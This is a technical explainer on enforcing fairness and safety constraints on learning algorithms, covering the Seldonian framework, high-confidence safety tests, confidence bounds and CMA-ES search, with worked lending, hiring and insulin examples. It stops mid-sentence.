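# Enforcing fairness and safety constraints on learning algorithms with evolutionary and other black-box search

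## What does it mean to constrain a learner without access to its loss function?

Fairness and safety constraints are limits on a machine-learning model's behaviour that it must meet regardless of its accuracy. A lender may require that its model approve men and women at similar rates, and a hospital may require that a new dosing rule cause no more harm than the old one. Many methods impose such limits by changing the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Other methods generate candidate models, score each one and keep the best that meets the limits, without using knowledge of how the score is computed.

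The best-developed of these approaches is the Seldonian framework, which combines a search for a model with a statistical test that limits the probability of returning a model that breaks the constraint. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) named the framework after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The group published an extended version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in *Science* in 2019.

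### Loss functions and gradients

A model's parameters, usually written θ, are its adjustable numbers. In a simple loan model, they are the weights that multiply each fact about an applicant (income, debts, years in work) before the results are added up to get a score. A loss function measures the error that a learning algorithm reduces during training. For a model that predicts a quantity, a common choice is the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − outcome)² over the data.

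Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. Thomas and colleagues describe it more generally as finding a solution θ, within a set Θ of allowed solutions, that maximises an objective f(θ), such as the negative mean squared error. The true f depends on everyone the model will ever be applied to, so the algorithm must estimate it from a sample.

The usual tool for this search is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. A positive slope means that a small increase in that parameter raises the loss, so the parameter should go down. Gradient descent repeats the step

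θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size. One gradient gives a direction for all the parameters at once, which is why the method copes with very large models. It does need a loss that changes gradually as the parameters change.

### Fairness and safety as numbers

Suppose a loan model decides on 100 applications from each of two groups, and that we know whether each applicant would repay, even those the model refuses.

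| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| of these, approved | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| of these, approved | 10 (25%) | 9 (15%) |
| All approved | 55 (55%) | 39 (39%) |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model fails it, with 55% against 39%. Disparate impact compares the same two rates as a ratio, the smaller over the larger. The "four-fifths rule" of US employment law puts the lowest acceptable ratio at 0.8, and here it is 39/55, or 0.71. (Thomas and colleagues warn that machine-learning researchers use "disparate impact" in a way that does not always match the legal concept.)

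Two other definitions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

Pr(approved, given group A and would repay) = Pr(approved, given group B and would repay)

The model satisfies this, at 75% each. Equalized odds also requires the same equality among people who would default, and the model fails that requirement, at 25% against 15%.

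A lender can satisfy one of these definitions while violating another. If the lender approved six more of group B's future defaulters, equalized odds would hold and the approval ratio would rise to 0.82, above the four-fifths line, but demographic parity would still fail by ten points. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 60 and the 40 who repay. That would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, which is one of Hardt and colleagues' objections to demographic parity. Their other objection is that a lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

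Exact equality is too much to ask of any model, so in practice the requirement includes a tolerance. For demographic parity, Thomas and colleagues define

g(θ) = |approval rate in A − approval rate in B| − ε

and count a model as acceptable when g(θ) is at most 0. In their classification experiments ε was 0.15. With that tolerance the model in the table has g = 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01, a narrow violation, and a single extra approval in group B would bring g down to 0. The function g, together with δ, the probability of violation that the user will allow, makes up a behavioural constraint. Strictly, g refers to rates in the whole population, and a table of 200 people gives only an estimate of it.

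A safety requirement can take the same form. Thomas and colleagues considered a rule, or policy, that sets how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. The user picks a number r′ that scores each day, with lower values for worse days, and the constraint is

g(θ) = (average r′ under the old policy) − (average r′ under the new policy θ)

If r′ is −1 on a day with low blood sugar and 0 on any other day, g is the share of bad days under the new policy minus the share under the old one. A policy that raised that share from 4% to 6% would have g = 0.02 and be unacceptable. The user has to be able to recognise a bad day, but need not know in advance which policies lead to one.

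### Why approval rates give gradient descent nothing to follow

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose model score exceeds 0.50, and an applicant in group B scores 0.48. A tiny change in the model's weights might raise the score to 0.481, which changes neither the decision nor the group's approval rate. More tiny changes have no effect either, until the score passes 0.50. In a group of 100 applicants, the approval rate then jumps by a full percentage point. The approval rate is therefore a step function of the weights, with a slope that is zero on every step and undefined at every jump. A larger data set makes the jumps smaller (0.001 of a percentage point with 100,000 applicants in the group), but the slope between them is still zero.

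*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls requirements built from counts of yes/no decisions "rate constraints". These include many fairness definitions, minimum recall, and limits on how many decisions may change when a new model replaces an old one. Non-differentiability is a problem for classification in particular. *FairGBM* (2022) points out that common fairness measures for models that predict a quantity are already differentiable.

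Gradient methods replace the stepwise yes/no decision with a smooth function φ of t, the signed distance between score and threshold. One choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Another is t itself, which amounts to limiting the covariance between group membership and score, a popular method according to *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023).

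The substitute can be satisfied while the real requirement is badly violated. For example, two groups might each have ten applicants. In the first, one applicant is 9 points above the threshold and nine are 1 point below it. In the second, nine are 1 point above and one is 9 points below. The average distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance substitute is satisfied, yet the approval rates are 10% and 90%. Cotter and colleagues note that relaxed constraints may also restrict a model more than the original would.

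How much this matters depends on how closely the substitute approximates the step. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) show in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* that if φ assigns every applicant in the data a value within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap between groups measured with φ is at most ε, then the real gap on those data is at most ε + γ. This bound holds for φ that stay between 0 and 1 and are symmetric about the threshold, which rules out the covariance version. They also trained models on two standard data sets, one of adults' incomes (32,561 records) and one of law students (20,798 records), each time requesting a given minimum ratio between the groups' rates. The models fell well short of the requested ratio with an ordinary sigmoid but matched it closely with one fifty times steeper.

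So gradient methods can enforce these definitions. Khatti and colleagues did not find their models harder to train with a steep substitute, even though it is nearly flat away from the threshold, which could bring back the original problem. As a compromise, *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) uses a smooth substitute only where a gradient is needed, to adjust the model, and uses the real rates to set the constraint's weight. All of these methods require computing gradients through the model.

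A constraint differs from a penalty, which adds λ times the unfairness to the loss and leaves the user to find a good λ. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because a requirement such as "80% recall in India" means the same thing however many other requirements there are, whereas the effect of each penalty weight depends on the others. In Khatti and colleagues' experiments on the law students, increasing λ did not consistently reduce unfairness.

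### Searching with scores alone

Black-box optimisation is the search for good inputs to a function using only its output values, not its formula or gradient. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) reviews the field, which developed around problems where a design can be evaluated only by running a simulation. The simplest method is random search. For the loan model, it would draw 1,000 sets of weights at random, count the correct decisions and measure the approval gap for each, discard every set with a gap above 15 points, and keep the most accurate of the rest. The staircase is not a problem here, because the method compares whole models and doesn't use a slope.

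Sixty independent random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of the range sampled (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), whatever the shape of the function. But when a model has thousands of parameters, even the best 5% of random settings may be useless. Better methods use the scores so far to choose what to try next. Bayesian optimisation fits a quickly computed approximation to those scores, which helps when each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, shifts its random draws towards the candidates that ranked best. However, *Discovering Multiple Algorithm Configurations* (2023) describes plain random search as a strong baseline in higher dimensions.

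### Four levels of access

"Without access to its loss function" can describe several situations, and what a search can do depends on which parts of the learner it can access.

A user with gradient access has the model and the loss and can differentiate both, so they can use smooth substitutes and ordinary gradient descent. Seldonian algorithms can also work this way. A loan tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library, trains a logistic regression by gradient descent while requiring the ratio between men's and women's approval rates to be at least 0.9, with δ = 0.05. Here, "any learner" means any differentiable model.

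Parameter access means that the user can set θ to any value and score the resulting model on data, but has no useful gradient. The UMass tutorial *Candidate Selection* searches the model's parameters this way with Powell, a general-purpose black-box optimiser. In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues used gradient descent for regression but CMA-ES for classification, where their objective was the share of correct decisions. Both that share and the constraint change in steps as θ varies, so neither has a useful gradient. At this level of access, "any learner" means any model fully described by a list of numbers short enough to search.

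Often the user has only retraining access, meaning they can run a program that takes some settings and data and returns a finished model. The settings might be the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a term that discourages large weights. A black-box search can still choose these settings. *Discovering Multiple Algorithm Configurations* uses CMA-ES to do this for existing algorithms, starting from a configuration already known to be reasonable. Each candidate requires a full training run, and the search can find only models that the program produces under some setting. But this approach works even on programs whose inner workings nobody outside the vendor has seen.

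A user with only query access to a trained model can send it cases and read its answers but cannot change it, so any correction has to happen outside the model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equal opportunity and equalized odds by applying a different threshold to the score in each group, sometimes with randomization. Building the rule requires data on scores, group membership and outcomes, and applying it requires each person's score and group. Needing the group limits where the rule can be used, because a lender, for example, may not know an applicant's group or may not be allowed to use it.

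Sometimes the model is open but the fairness metric is a black box. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) considers cases where a learner can obtain a metric's value for any classifier but cannot write the metric down, for example because it depends on legally protected data. The method evaluates the metric on a few chosen classifiers, calculates weights from the results and uses them to adjust the predicted probabilities of an already trained model without retraining it.

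Published Seldonian search mostly uses parameter access, and when it does, it replaces the learner's own training. A bank that buys a training program from a vendor cannot add this kind of search and still keep the program's training algorithm. The search keeps the model's form, such as a weighted sum of an applicant's features, but finds the weights itself, without using the vendor's algorithm or its loss function.

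## Why does a Seldonian guarantee hold whatever search method is used?

A Seldonian algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses one part to search for a model and the other to test the single model that the search proposes. The limit on the probability of returning an unacceptable model comes entirely from the test. The search can therefore use CMA-ES, gradient descent or even random guessing. A poor search makes the algorithm more likely to return no model, but it cannot raise the probability of returning an unacceptable one above the limit.

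### The Seldonian optimisation problem

Ordinary training looks for a good model. Thomas and colleagues start from the designer's task, which is to find a good learning algorithm. They write a for the algorithm, D for the data it receives and a(D) for the model it returns. The Seldonian optimisation problem is

maximise f(a) over the algorithms a that the designer considers,

subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i from 1 to n.

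Here f measures how useful the algorithm is, for example by the expected accuracy of its models, and each pair (g_i, δ_i) is a behavioural constraint. The data set D is random, so a(D) is too. Suppose δ is 0.05 and 1,000 lenders each draw a fresh data set from the same population and run the algorithm. No more than about 50 should get a model that breaks the constraint.

The function g can include a probability separate from δ. In one of Thomas and colleagues' examples, a neural network classifies tumours, and g is at most 0 when the network calls no more than 0.1% of malignant tumours benign. The 0.1% limits how often a given network misses a malignant tumour, while δ limits the probability of drawing a data set that leads the algorithm to return a network with a higher miss rate.

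Each constraint has its own δ, so two constraints at 0.1 each could leave up to a 20% chance that the model breaks at least one. A user who wants both to hold at once can merge them into a single function. Thomas and colleagues define this function in the 2017 preprint as 0 when both constraints hold and 1 otherwise.

Finding the best possible algorithm is generally intractable, so any algorithm that satisfies the constraints counts as Seldonian, even if it only tries to make f large.

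The idea came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from the results of earlier decisions. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a method for high-confidence policy improvement, which guarantees with high probability that a new policy will perform better than the old one. This method treats only a drop in performance as undesirable behaviour, while the later Seldonian framework lets the user choose the definition. Thomas and colleagues first submitted the framework to *Science* in November 2016. The 2017 preprint contained algorithms for regression and reinforcement learning, and the version that *Science* published in November 2019 added one for classification, with an interface in which the user types a formula for g.

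### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

A model's approval gap in the whole population is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it, so a given model θ is either acceptable or not, and Pr(θ is acceptable) is either 1 or 0. Requiring each model to satisfy Pr(θ is acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ therefore amounts to "choose an acceptable model", which does not help a user who cannot tell which models are acceptable.

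Thomas and colleagues constrain a(D), the model that the whole procedure produces, including the selection step. Calculating a confidence level for each model from the data, and letting the search choose any model that reaches 1 − δ, would limit the error only for each model taken separately. A search through many models could then select those for which the calculation was wrong.

Chance-constrained programming, an older field, also puts probabilities into constraints. Its probabilities usually describe how a given solution will perform in a random future environment, and most of its methods require the user to know the distribution of those environments. A lender rarely knows the distribution of future applicants.

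### Comparison with a penalty weight

In the preprint, Thomas and colleagues use a simulated hiring problem to show why the weight λ of a fairness penalty is hard to choose. A model predicts applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and résumé quality equals aptitude plus random noise with the same standard deviation. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' average prediction errors, and the user wants it to be at most 0.1.

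Even with unlimited data, ordinary regression predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the résumé score. The average member of group A then gets a prediction of 0.67 instead of 1, and the average member of group B gets −0.67 instead of −1. The predictions are on average a third of a point too low for group A and a third of a point too high for group B, so the average errors differ by 0.67.

Thomas and colleagues trained models with various penalty weights λ on 1,000 simulated training sets. The smallest λ that brought the average gap below 0.1 was about 4.9. Half that weight left the gap well above the limit, while double the weight made the gap small enough but the mean squared error unnecessarily large. They could find this value only because they had written the simulation and could generate as much data as they liked, which a real employer cannot do.

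The right weight also depends on whether the formula penalises the gap or its square. If the prediction is s times the résumé score, the gap is 2(1 − s) and the mean squared error is 3s² − 4s + 2. The preprint's formula adds λ times the gap to the error, and minimising the sum gives a gap of 0.1 at λ = 0.85. With the square of the gap, the same result requires λ = 4.25, which is closer to the published 4.9 and suggests that the simulation used the square.

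Under either formula, a limit of ε = 0.1 requires s to be at least 0.95, which raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. Thomas and colleagues argue that users can choose ε more easily than λ because ε has the same units as the prediction errors.

Neither number protects a user from an unrepresentative sample. However heavy the penalty, a model can have no gap in a small data set and a large one in the population.

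### Splitting the data and testing one candidate

The basic Seldonian algorithm has four steps.

1. Divide the data into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂. (For regression, Thomas and colleagues put 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.)
2. Candidate selection: use D₁ to choose one model, the candidate θ_c.
3. Safety test: use D₂ to calculate U(θ_c, D₂), a high-confidence upper bound on g(θ_c), for each constraint.
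4. Return θ_c if every bound is at most 0. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

The method for calculating U must have one property. For any model θ chosen without looking at D₂,

Pr(g(θ) ≤ U(θ, D₂)) ≥ 1 − δ.

In other words, the bound may fall below the true value for at most a share δ of possible safety data sets.

The UMass Amherst tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, written by the framework's developers, warns against calling its algorithm "the" Seldonian algorithm, because other designs could satisfy the same constraints.

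The algorithm stops after one failed test. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to models that re-encode people's data for other models to use. Its algorithm does not try a second candidate after a failure, because each further test would give an unacceptable model another chance to pass by luck.

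### Why NSF counts as acceptable

An algorithm may have to return NSF because there is too little data for the δ the user requested, or because the user's constraints conflict. *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's overview of the framework, gives the example of common fairness definitions that no model can satisfy together. Since NSF is a possible output, g(NSF) must also have a value, and the published versions differ on what it is.

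The 2017 preprint prints g(NSF) > 0, which would make every NSF a violation. This must be a mistake, because Thomas and colleagues also state that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian. The supplement to the *Science* paper has g(NSF) ≤ 0. In a later paper, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) set g(NSF) = 0 and describe returning NSF as always fair. Luo and colleagues also set g(NSF) = 0 in their later paper.

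A user could therefore satisfy any constraint with an algorithm that never returns a model. The constraints allow this, so the designer has to choose an f that gives such an algorithm a low score.

The convention makes most sense when the user has something to fall back on. In the insulin example from the previous section, NSF means the patient stays on the old dosing policy. Since g compares the new policy with the old one, the old policy has g = 0 exactly and so satisfies the constraint. But a lender that gets NSF and keeps its existing rule may still be using an unfair one. Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework may not be usable when someone must adopt a new model.

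### Why the search cannot weaken the guarantee

The proof requires that the candidate data and safety data be independent and that U be a valid bound for any model chosen without the safety data. With a single constraint, the algorithm fails if it returns a model with g > 0.

1. Suppose the candidate data have some particular value d₁, which includes any random numbers that the search uses. The search can then produce only one candidate, θ_c. It makes no difference how the search arrives at it.
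2. Because D₂ is independent of D₁, knowing d₁ does not change the probabilities of the possible safety data sets. From the point of view of the safety data, θ_c is simply one particular model, and the bound is valid for it: Pr(g(θ_c) > U(θ_c, D₂), given D₁ = d₁) ≤ δ.
3. If the algorithm fails, then θ_c passed the test, so U(θ_c, D₂) ≤ 0, and θ_c is unacceptable, so g(θ_c) > 0. Together these imply g(θ_c) > U(θ_c, D₂). By step 2, this has a probability of at most δ.
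4. Steps 1 to 3 work for every possible d₁. Averaging over all of them, the probability of failure is at most δ.

When there are several constraints, the same argument applies to each, because the algorithm returns a model only if every bound is at most 0. Weber and colleagues state the result in this form for constraints on the delayed effects of a decision, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after a bank decides on a loan.

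Luo and colleagues prove the guarantee by contradiction. If the algorithm failed too often, the bound would have to be wrong too often, which contradicts the bound's definition. They do not write out the step of fixing the candidate data, and they swap a strict and a non-strict inequality, but switching the two signs back repairs the argument. They add that the theorem holds however the candidate is selected.

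The proof also shows how the search affects the failure rate within the 5% limit. An acceptable candidate cannot cause a failure, whether or not it passes the test. If a search finds acceptable candidates on 90% of data sets, failures can occur only on the other 10%, so the overall rate is at most 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. A search that proposed only unacceptable models would still have a failure rate of at most 5%, but every model it returned would be unacceptable.

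Step 1 places almost no restrictions on the search. The candidate could come from a vendor's secret program, an employee's hunch, or training with a badly chosen λ. Thomas and colleagues built a version of their regression algorithm that includes a penalty in the search. If the penalty's weight is too low, the algorithm may return more NSFs, but the safety test still limits the probability of returning an unfair model.

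The search may use the number of records in the safety data, which helps it predict how strict the test will be, but it must not use their contents. UMass Amherst likewise states that the algorithm is Seldonian however it computes the candidate, as long as it does not use the safety data to do so.

### What goes wrong without the split

Suppose a lender skips the split, calculates the bound for every model on the same data, and keeps the most accurate model whose bound is at most 0. Each bound is still valid for its own model. But suppose 20 of the models are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If they pass independently of one another, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If no two ever pass on the same data set, the probability is 20 × 5%, or 100%.

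Thomas and colleagues give the general ceiling on the probability of error as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of models available to the search. With δ = 0.05, the ceiling is 10% for two models and 100%, which guarantees nothing, for 20 or more. A model with adjustable weights has infinitely many settings, so its ceiling is also 100%.

The search makes the problem worse if unfair models tend to be more accurate, as in the hiring example, because an unfair model that passes by luck will often beat the fair ones and become the model the lender uses. After the data are split, the search can still pick a model that looks fair in the candidate data only by luck, but that luck does not carry over to the safety data.

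For example, Luo and colleagues used validation data to tune several earlier methods for fair representation learning, preferring settings that met the fairness limit on that data. Four of the methods met the limit on the validation data but still had a large probability of exceeding it on new data.

### Two ways to calculate the bound

The simplest safety tests turn the safety data into m independent values Z₁, …, Z_m, each an unbiased estimate of g, meaning that it would equal g on average over many samples. Write Z̄ for their average. Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

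U = Z̄ + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

where b is the range, the largest possible value minus the smallest. The bound based on Student's t-statistic is

U = Z̄ + (σ/√m) t

where σ is the standard deviation of the values and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For large m and δ = 0.05, t is about 1.65.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 simulated patients under both an old and a new dosing rule. It records 1 for a patient whom only the new rule harms, −1 for one whom only the old rule harms, and 0 for everyone else. The new rule alone harms 30 patients and the old rule alone harms 60. The recorded values have an average of −0.03, a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a range of 2. The hospital chooses δ = 0.05.

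| | Average | Margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | −0.03 | 1.65 × 0.3/√1000 = 0.016 | −0.014 | Return the new rule |
| Hoeffding | −0.03 | 2 × √(ln 20/2000) = 0.077 | +0.047 | NSF |

The two bounds give opposite results for the same candidate on the same data. Hoeffding's margin is five times as wide because it depends only on the range and must cover the worst case, in which half the values are 1 and half are −1. The t bound takes into account that 91% of the values here are 0. If the average stayed the same, the candidate would need about 6,700 patients to pass under Hoeffding's bound and about 270 under the t bound.

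Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the values be independent and lie within a known range. The t bound is exact only under an assumption of normality, which UMass Amherst states as a requirement that the average of the values follow a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for large samples, but how large they must be depends on the data. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on the t bound or on another approximation, such as the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They object to calling such an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed problems, when real problems are only approximately normal.

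The approximation can fail when harms are rare. Suppose the tumour network misses 0.2% of malignant tumours, twice the 0.1% limit, and the safety data contain 1,000 malignant cases. The probability that the network catches all 1,000 is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. Then every safety value is −0.001, the standard deviation is 0, and the t bound is also −0.001, so the network passes. The failure rate is therefore 13.5%, although the user asked for at most 5%. Hoeffding's bound on the same data would be about +0.038, so the algorithm would return NSF.

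Despite this weakness, researchers often use the t bound in published work. Thomas and colleagues defend it by pointing out that high-risk medical research relies on the same kind of approximation. Luo and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality and found it too conservative for their data sets.

Their guarantee holds even if the search is bad, but it also assumes that their bound on unfairness is valid. They want to limit unfairness in every later model that uses their encoded data, so they train an "adversary", a model optimized to make predictions as unfair as possible, and bound the unfairness of its predictions. If a more effective adversary exists, the calculated bound may be too low.

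### Bounds for differences and ratios between groups

Many fairness constraints compare two groups' rates, so no single person's record gives an estimate of g. To estimate a difference in approval rates, Luo and colleagues pair people from group A with people from group B. Each pair counts as 1 if the model approves only the person from group A, −1 if it approves only the person from group B, and 0 otherwise. The average over many pairs estimates the difference.

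The constraint limits the absolute value of this difference, and averaging absolute values over pairs would give the wrong answer. (Two groups with identical approval rates of 50% would produce an average of 0.5.) The solution is to calculate an interval [c_l, c_u] for the signed difference, allowing an error probability of δ/2 at each end. The upper bound on g is then

max(|c_l|, |c_u|) − ε.

For example, suppose a loan model approves 50% of 500 people in group A and 42% of 500 in group B, a difference of 0.08. With δ = 0.05, the t interval runs from about 0.018 to 0.142. If ε is 0.15, the bound on g is 0.142 − 0.15 = −0.008, and the model passes. If ε were 0.10, the bound would be +0.042 and the algorithm would return NSF, even though the observed difference is below the limit.

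Bounding the ratio between two groups' rates requires an interval for each rate. The lowest plausible value of B's rate divided by A's is the lower end of B's interval divided by the upper end of A's. Exchanging the groups gives a second value, and the smaller of the two is a lower bound on the ratio. This calculation uses four interval ends, so allowing an error probability of δ/4 for each keeps the total error probability at or below δ.

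In the loan example, the intervals are about 0.450 to 0.550 for group A and 0.370 to 0.470 for group B. The lower bound on the ratio is 0.370/0.550, or about 0.67. If the constraint requires a ratio of at least 0.8 (the four-fifths rule), the algorithm returns NSF because this bound is too low, even though the observed ratio is 0.84.

The error probabilities can be added because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). This holds however the errors are related, but the intervals widen as the number of rates grows. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues compared people of five marital statuses. Their adversary guesses each person's status, so there are 25 rates, one for each combination of true and guessed status. Each interval has two ends, so with δ = 0.1, each end gets an error probability of 0.1/50, or 0.002. In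 a large sample, each end is then about 2.9 standard errors from the observed rate, compared with 1.6 for a single difference between two groups.

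## How does evolutionary search find a model likely to pass the safety test?

Candidate selection tries many models on the candidate data and proposes the one with the best score. If a model looks likely to pass the safety test, its score is its performance. If it looks likely to fail, it gets a score below that of every model expected to pass. CMA-ES is a common optimiser for this search. Weber and colleagues used it in all their experiments, with 60% of the data for the search and 40% for the safety test.

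### Predicting the result of the test

The simplest search ignores the constraint and picks the model that performs best on the candidate data. According to UMass Amherst, this model will often be unsafe, and the algorithm will then return NSF. In the hiring example, ordinary regression has a gap of 0.67 and the limit is 0.1, so it would almost always fail the test.

So the search estimates the bound that the safety test will calculate. It uses the test's own formula but takes the average and the standard deviation from the candidate data:

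predicted bound = Z̄₁ + (SD₁/√m) t

Here Z̄₁ and SD₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates of g in the candidate data, m is the number of estimates in the safety data, and t is the same quantile as in the test. The formula uses m because the margin in the real test depends on the size of the safety data. With 200 candidate records and 800 safety records, using 200 for m would make the predicted margin twice as wide as the real one.

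According to UMass Amherst, this prediction can work well when performance and the constraint are aligned, but tends to be over-confident when they conflict. In that case, the best-performing models are closest to the limit, and some are on the right side of it only by luck. If 100 models have the same true g and their estimates vary independently, the luckiest will look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. A search usually tries similar models one after another, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

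UMass Amherst's remedy is to double the margin during the search:

predicted bound = Z̄₁ + 2 (SD₁/√m) t

The safety test uses the ordinary margin, and the hospital's new dosing rule passed it with a bound of −0.014. Suppose the rule has the same average (−0.03) and spread on 1,000 patients in the candidate data. The doubled margin is about 0.031, which makes the predicted bound about +0.001, so the search narrowly rejects a rule that would pass the safety test. If the number of patients harmed by the new rule but not the old one had been 29 instead of 30, the predicted bound would have been just below 0.

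Doubling the margin makes the model that the search chooses more likely to pass the safety test. If the candidate data give the true average and spread, and δ is 0.05, a model whose predicted bound is exactly 0 with the ordinary margin has only a 50% chance of passing, because the average in the safety data is as likely to be above the true average as below it. The chance is 95% for a model whose predicted bound is exactly 0 with the doubled margin. However, the search also rejects some good models, such as the dosing rule, which would have had about a 94% chance of passing.

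UMass Amherst calls the doubling "a hack", and its *Advanced Topics* lists finding a more principled replacement as an open problem. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) still doubles the width for the same reason, and Luo and colleagues also widen the interval in their 2025 method. Their safety test relies on a trained adversary. Training a new one from scratch for every model in the search would take too long, so the search predicts the result with a less thorough version of the test.

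*Variants*, the documentation of a small software project, suggests adding two margins instead of doubling one. For Hoeffding's inequality and values between 0 and 1, the total is

√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m₁))

where m₁ is the number of candidate records. If the two parts of the data are equal in size, this is the same as doubling. With 200 candidate records, 800 safety records and δ = 0.05, the sum is 0.130, while doubling gives only 0.087. With the sizes reversed, the sum is still 0.130, but doubling gives 0.173. The sum is therefore more cautious when the search has little data to go on. But it allows only for the random error in one model's estimate, not for the luck that comes from searching through many.

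### The barrier function

Many optimisers can maximise a score but cannot handle a separate constraint. UMass solves this by building the constraint into the score, as a barrier function:

- if every predicted bound is at most 0, the score is the model's performance on the candidate data;
- otherwise, the score is −100,000 minus the sum of the predicted bounds that are above 0.

(In optimisation more generally, a barrier function often means a penalty that grows as a solution approaches the limit from the permitted side. The tutorial's version leaves permitted models alone.)

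The last term lets the search move towards the limit before it has found any model that passes. A model with a predicted bound of 0.05 scores −100,000.05, and one with 0.40 scores −100,000.40. Without the term, every model predicted to fail would score exactly −100,000, and an optimiser that started among such models could not use the scores to choose a direction. The search would often start among them, because the tutorial begins from the ordinary least-squares solution, which ignores the constraint.

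The constant has to be lower than the performance of any model worth considering. In the tutorial, performance is the negative mean squared error, and −100,000 is low enough. But if a model predicts house prices in dollars and is typically wrong by $400, its performance is about −160,000, and the search would prefer almost any failing model to it. The user would need to lower the constant or measure prices in thousands of dollars.

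### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over models and repeatedly adjusts it. The distribution has a centre θ̄, a step size σ that sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix C that sets its shape. If a model has two parameters, the trial models form an elliptical cloud, and C determines how elongated the ellipse is and which way it points. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the formulas. Each round, called a generation, has five steps.

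1. Sampling. Draw K trial models, θₖ = θ̄ + σyₖ, where each yₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C.

2. Ranking. Score the trial models and sort them from best to worst. Write y₍₁₎ for the step that led to the best one, y₍₂₎ for the next, and so on.

3. Recombination. Average the steps of the best half, with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … that add up to 1, and move the centre:

 ⟨y⟩ = Σ wᵢ y₍ᵢ₎, θ̄ ← θ̄ + σ⟨y⟩

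4. Step-size control. Update a running total of recent moves, called an evolution path, and compare its length with the length E that it would have on average if the ranking were random:

 p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) C^(−1/2) ⟨y⟩

 σ ← σ exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E − 1)]

5. Covariance update. Keep most of the old matrix and add the directions that have worked:

 p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) ⟨y⟩

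 C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢ y₍ᵢ₎ y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ

The letters c_σ, c_c, c₁ and c_μ are learning rates, d_σ damps changes in the step size, and μ_eff = 1/Σwᵢ² measures how many models effectively contribute to the average. Hansen supplies default values for all of them and advises users not to change them. The main exception is K, the number of trial models. Its default is 4 + 3 ln d, where d is the number of parameters and the logarithmic term is rounded down. This gives 6 trial models for two parameters and 24 for a thousand. A larger K makes the search slower but less likely to settle on a solution that is only locally good.

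Step 4 adjusts σ according to whether successive moves point in similar directions. If they do, the path becomes long and σ increases, because the search could have covered the same distance in fewer, larger steps. If the moves cancel each other out, the path is short and σ decreases. The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that path lengths are comparable in every direction.

The last term in step 5 makes steps like the successful ones more likely in the next generation. The product y₍ᵢ₎ y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ is the same for a step and its opposite, so this term is no different whether the search is moving steadily in one direction or back and forth. The path p_c adds this information because opposite moves cancel out in it. Over many generations, C comes to reflect how sharply the score changes in each direction, much as quasi-Newton methods estimate a function's curvature from its gradients.

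These formulas omit two refinements in Hansen's defaults. The defaults also give negative weights to the worst half of the trial models, to narrow the cloud in bad directions, and they pause the update of p_c when p_σ is unusually long.

### One generation with a constraint

In the hiring example, a model multiplies an applicant's résumé score by a slope s, and here it can also add a constant b. In the whole population, the mean squared error is 3s² − 4s + 2 + b², and the gap between the groups' average errors is 2|1 − s|. Suppose the employer accepts a gap of up to 0.3 and has about 5,000 applicants in the safety data, which makes the doubled margin roughly 0.1. The predicted bound is then

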